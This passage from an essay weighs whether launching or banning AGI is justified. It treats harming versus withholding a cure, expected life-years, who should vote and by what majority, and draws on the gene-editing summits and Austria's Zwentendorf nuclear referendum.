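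### Withholding a cure

The right that Hansson describes protects people from what others do to them, and nobody caused the ageing of the man in his eighties. If withholding a cure from him is less serious than killing the woman, the case for launching is weaker than it would be if only the years of life at stake mattered.

In an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, a commenter who wants AI to advance faster wrote that if he got cancer and somebody prevented a cure from arriving in time, that person would have harmed him. Another replied that a patient can sue a factory whose emissions gave him cancer, but not a scientist who retires a year before she would have discovered the cure, or the agency that refused her a grant. The first commenter then compared a ban on AI to holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation, because the government would be blocking progress by force, whereas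 the scientist merely stops contributing to it.

His critic agreed that the gunman harms the patient, but denied that force makes the difference. The critic argued that a surgeon who stops halfway through an operation and lets the patient die also harms him. Someone who forces a scientist to retire, on the other hand, harms her but not the patients she might have helped, because people have no right to the results of her work unless they have already paid for it. The critic also disliked the word "harm" because using it puts a heavier burden of proof on those who want regulation. The supporter of faster AI replied that lawsuits were irrelevant, since the patient would be dead either way.

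The critic explains the examples better. A surgeon has taken charge of a patient who depends on him, while a scientist doesn't owe any particular person a discovery. But a ban differs from a scientist's retirement because it stops willing people from helping one another. If a government banned a safe and effective heart drug out of mere distaste, most of us would say it had harmed the patients, even though they had no right to the chemist's labour.

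Whether a ban wrongs the people it stops depends largely on the reason for it. Suppose a man is driving at top speed through a crowded market to get his dying wife to hospital, and a police officer stops him. If his wife dies, the officer hasn't wronged her, because her husband had no right to endanger the crowd to save her. Yet we let ambulances speed through towns, because their drivers have training and sirens and the danger is small. Banning an AGI that has a 30% chance of killing everyone is like stopping the husband, whereas banning one that was very nearly safe would be more like stopping an ambulance.

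How far the work has got also matters. Ending research early resembles the scientist's retirement, since nobody can say whether the research would have succeeded or whom it would have saved. Leaving a finished, well-tested AGI switched off is closer to walking out of the operating theatre. Developers who build AGI quickly and then pause, as Bostrom's models often recommend, will have to justify each month of the pause to patients they could name.

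Even a small moral difference between harming people and withholding a benefit from them can change whether the launch is permissible when the possible gain is modest. In the 30% case, the launch takes an expected 12 years (0.3 × 40) from the average person, and a ban withholds an expected 14 (0.7 × 20). If a year withheld matters less than about 86% as much as a year taken away, the launch is wrong even though it raises average life expectancy. But if success would let people live 1,400 years, the ban withholds about 950 expected years, and a year withheld would have to matter less than 1.3% as much for the launch to be wrong. In that case, someone who rejects the launch because of this distinction must either give it enormous weight or deny that the extra centuries are worth much.

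### Who should decide

Häggström, who is 58, says that whether he lives to 65 depends more on Amodei than on almost anyone else. Letting American voters decide would be an improvement, but they are only about 3% of the people whose lives are at stake.

A national majority has a much better claim to refuse AGI than to launch it. A country may close its own factories without asking its neighbours, but it needs some agreement with them before it sends poisonous smoke across the border. If Americans banned AGI at home, patients in Kenya might lose a cure that they had no right to demand from American companies, whereas an American launch could kill Kenyans. A treaty that banned AGI everywhere would be harder to justify, because it would also stop Kenyans from building it themselves.

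A vote of all humanity would give everyone an equal say, if anybody could organise it, but the result could be disturbing. About three in ten people are under 18, and they have the most years to lose. If they couldn't vote, roughly three-quarters of voters would be over 30. If every voter then chose the option that gave them the longest life expectancy, the launch with a 30% risk of killing everyone would win easily. In practice many older voters would think of their children and grandchildren, but the children would depend on that affection, with no right to be represented. A fair procedure would have to represent them, for instance by giving parents extra votes.

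Giving the most say to those most affected by a decision, as some people favor, settles very little here, because the launch affects people in different ways. The old man gains twelve years of life expectancy and the young woman loses four, so he has about three times as much at stake on that measure. But she has ten times as much at stake if we measure what a failure would take from each of them. Weighted votes would therefore mostly reflect the opinions of whoever chose the weights.

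Whether a majority may deny the dying a chance of survival by banning AGI depends on what it is trying to protect. People may defend their own lives, and a majority that bans a very dangerous AGI is doing that, even though some patients will die who might have lived. A majority that merely finds a world of 150-year-olds distasteful cannot justify a ban that way. People who want to save their professions or way of life are somewhere in between, and their claim gets weaker as AGI gets safer. Hansson's demand for a fair exchange could reasonably apply to a ban too. If the healthy ask the sick to give up a chance of survival for everyone's safety, they owe the sick something substantial in return, such as much more money for medical research and easier access to experimental drugs.

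Many countries require more than a simple majority to change their constitutions, partly because such changes are hard to undo. Launching AGI might be impossible to undo, which is a good reason to require a majority of two-thirds or more. But a ban is also irreversible for anyone who dies while it lasts, and a two-thirds rule would let just over a third of voters keep it in force indefinitely. One solution is to require a large majority for a launch but make every ban expire after two or three years unless a simple majority renews it. A ban then couldn't become permanent merely because nobody voted to end it. The law would also need to tell developers which rule takes priority if a ban expires before a large majority has approved a launch. Otherwise, the two rules would contradict each other.

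### Gene editing and the missing consensus

Scientists have already tried to make a powerful technology wait for public agreement. In December 2015 the national academies of the United States and China and Britain's Royal Society hosted a summit in Washington on human gene editing. The most controversial kind was heritable editing, in which doctors alter sperm, eggs or embryos and the changes can pass to later generations. The organising committee said in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Gene therapy that changes only the patient could go ahead under existing rules. The committee thus treated a choice that people can make for themselves differently from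 one that also affects others, and one might distinguish a pill against ageing from AGI in the same way.

The committee thought that no proposed use yet met its conditions. Relias Media's *Human germline gene editing holds great promise, dire possibilities* reports that the committee considered the cases of most compelling benefit limited, noted that many countries banned the practice, and wanted the question revisited regularly as knowledge and opinions changed. The Royal Society's *International Gene Editing Summit* (2015) records that the academies' presidents welcomed the committee's call for them to keep leading a global discussion. But the committee didn't say who would measure the consensus, in which countries, or how much disagreement it could include. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human gene editing is a social and political matter* called the statement inconclusive. The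 Statement on Superintelligence, which asks for "strong public buy-in", doesn't answer these questions either.

Less than three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. He had recruited willing parents but hadn't waited for society to agree. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The news broke just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, and the summit's organising committee condemned what he had done. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) cites the earlier judgement that clinical use would be irresponsible. But the committee also said that it was time to define a route towards clinical trials. In its new list of conditions, it replaced consensus with "attention to societal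 effects", although nobody had reached consensus in the meantime or shown that it was impossible.

The demand still did some good. A third summit in 2023 again judged heritable editing unacceptable for the time being, dozens of countries prohibit it, and it has not become an ordinary part of medicine. Nobody held a vote, and the restraint has come mostly from laws and other scientists' disapproval. One determined researcher still ignored it. His experiment affected a few children and perhaps their descendants, but a single breach of a ban on AGI could affect everyone, so that ban would need much stronger enforcement.

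Few people lose much while heritable gene editing stays off limits, because most couples who carry a serious genetic disease can already have a healthy child by having doctors screen their embryos. The woman with cancer has no such alternative. An open-ended wait for consensus is therefore easier to defend for gene editing than for AGI, at least if AGI would bring the cures its supporters expect.

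### Austria's unused power station

Unlike the summit's committee, Austria specified who would vote, on what question, and how many votes would be enough. By 1978 engineers had finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube upstream from Vienna. Protests had grown during construction, and the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, put the decision to start the plant to a binding referendum on 5 November. About 64% of eligible voters took part, and 50.5% of them voted no, a margin of less than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million. The plant never produced nuclear power, and in December parliament banned generating electricity from nuclear fission in Austria without another referendum.

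The vote shows that a society can leave an expensive new machine switched off. Austria's case also resembles the plan to build AGI quickly and then decide whether to release it. But a finished AGI, unlike a reactor that nobody has started, might be dangerous even inside the laboratory. The Austrians could also take their time, because no rival could gain a lasting advantage over them by starting a similar reactor first.

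The count doesn't reliably show what voters thought of nuclear power. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some of his opponents probably voted against him rather than against nuclear power. In a referendum on AGI, many people would likewise be voting on the president or the owners of AI companies.

The result also depended on who could vote. Lower Austria, where the plant stands, voted narrowly in favour, while in Vorarlberg, several hundred kilometres to the west, more than four in five voters were against. An accident could also have harmed Germans and Czechoslovaks, who had no vote. Austrians, in turn, had no vote on the reactors that later began operating in Czechoslovakia, within about 60 kilometres of Austria. They had given up the benefits of nuclear power but still faced some of the danger. A country that was alone in banning AGI would be in a worse position, because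 distance gives some protection from a reactor but probably none from a superintelligence.

Austrians who wanted nuclear power still had electricity, partly from coal, and could campaign to reopen the question. In 1980 more than 400,000 people signed a petition to lift the ban, but parliament kept it. People who died waiting for AGI could not campaign for another vote, which is a reason to hold one much sooner than Austria needed to on nuclear power.

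Opinion on the plant was so evenly divided that a two-thirds rule would have decided the outcome. The plant would have stayed shut if starting it had required two-thirds of the vote, and opened if stopping it had required two-thirds. Since launching AGI could kill people who refused it, its supporters should have to win the two-thirds majority. That requirement becomes harder to defend as the risk falls and it becomes clearer how many people AGI could save.
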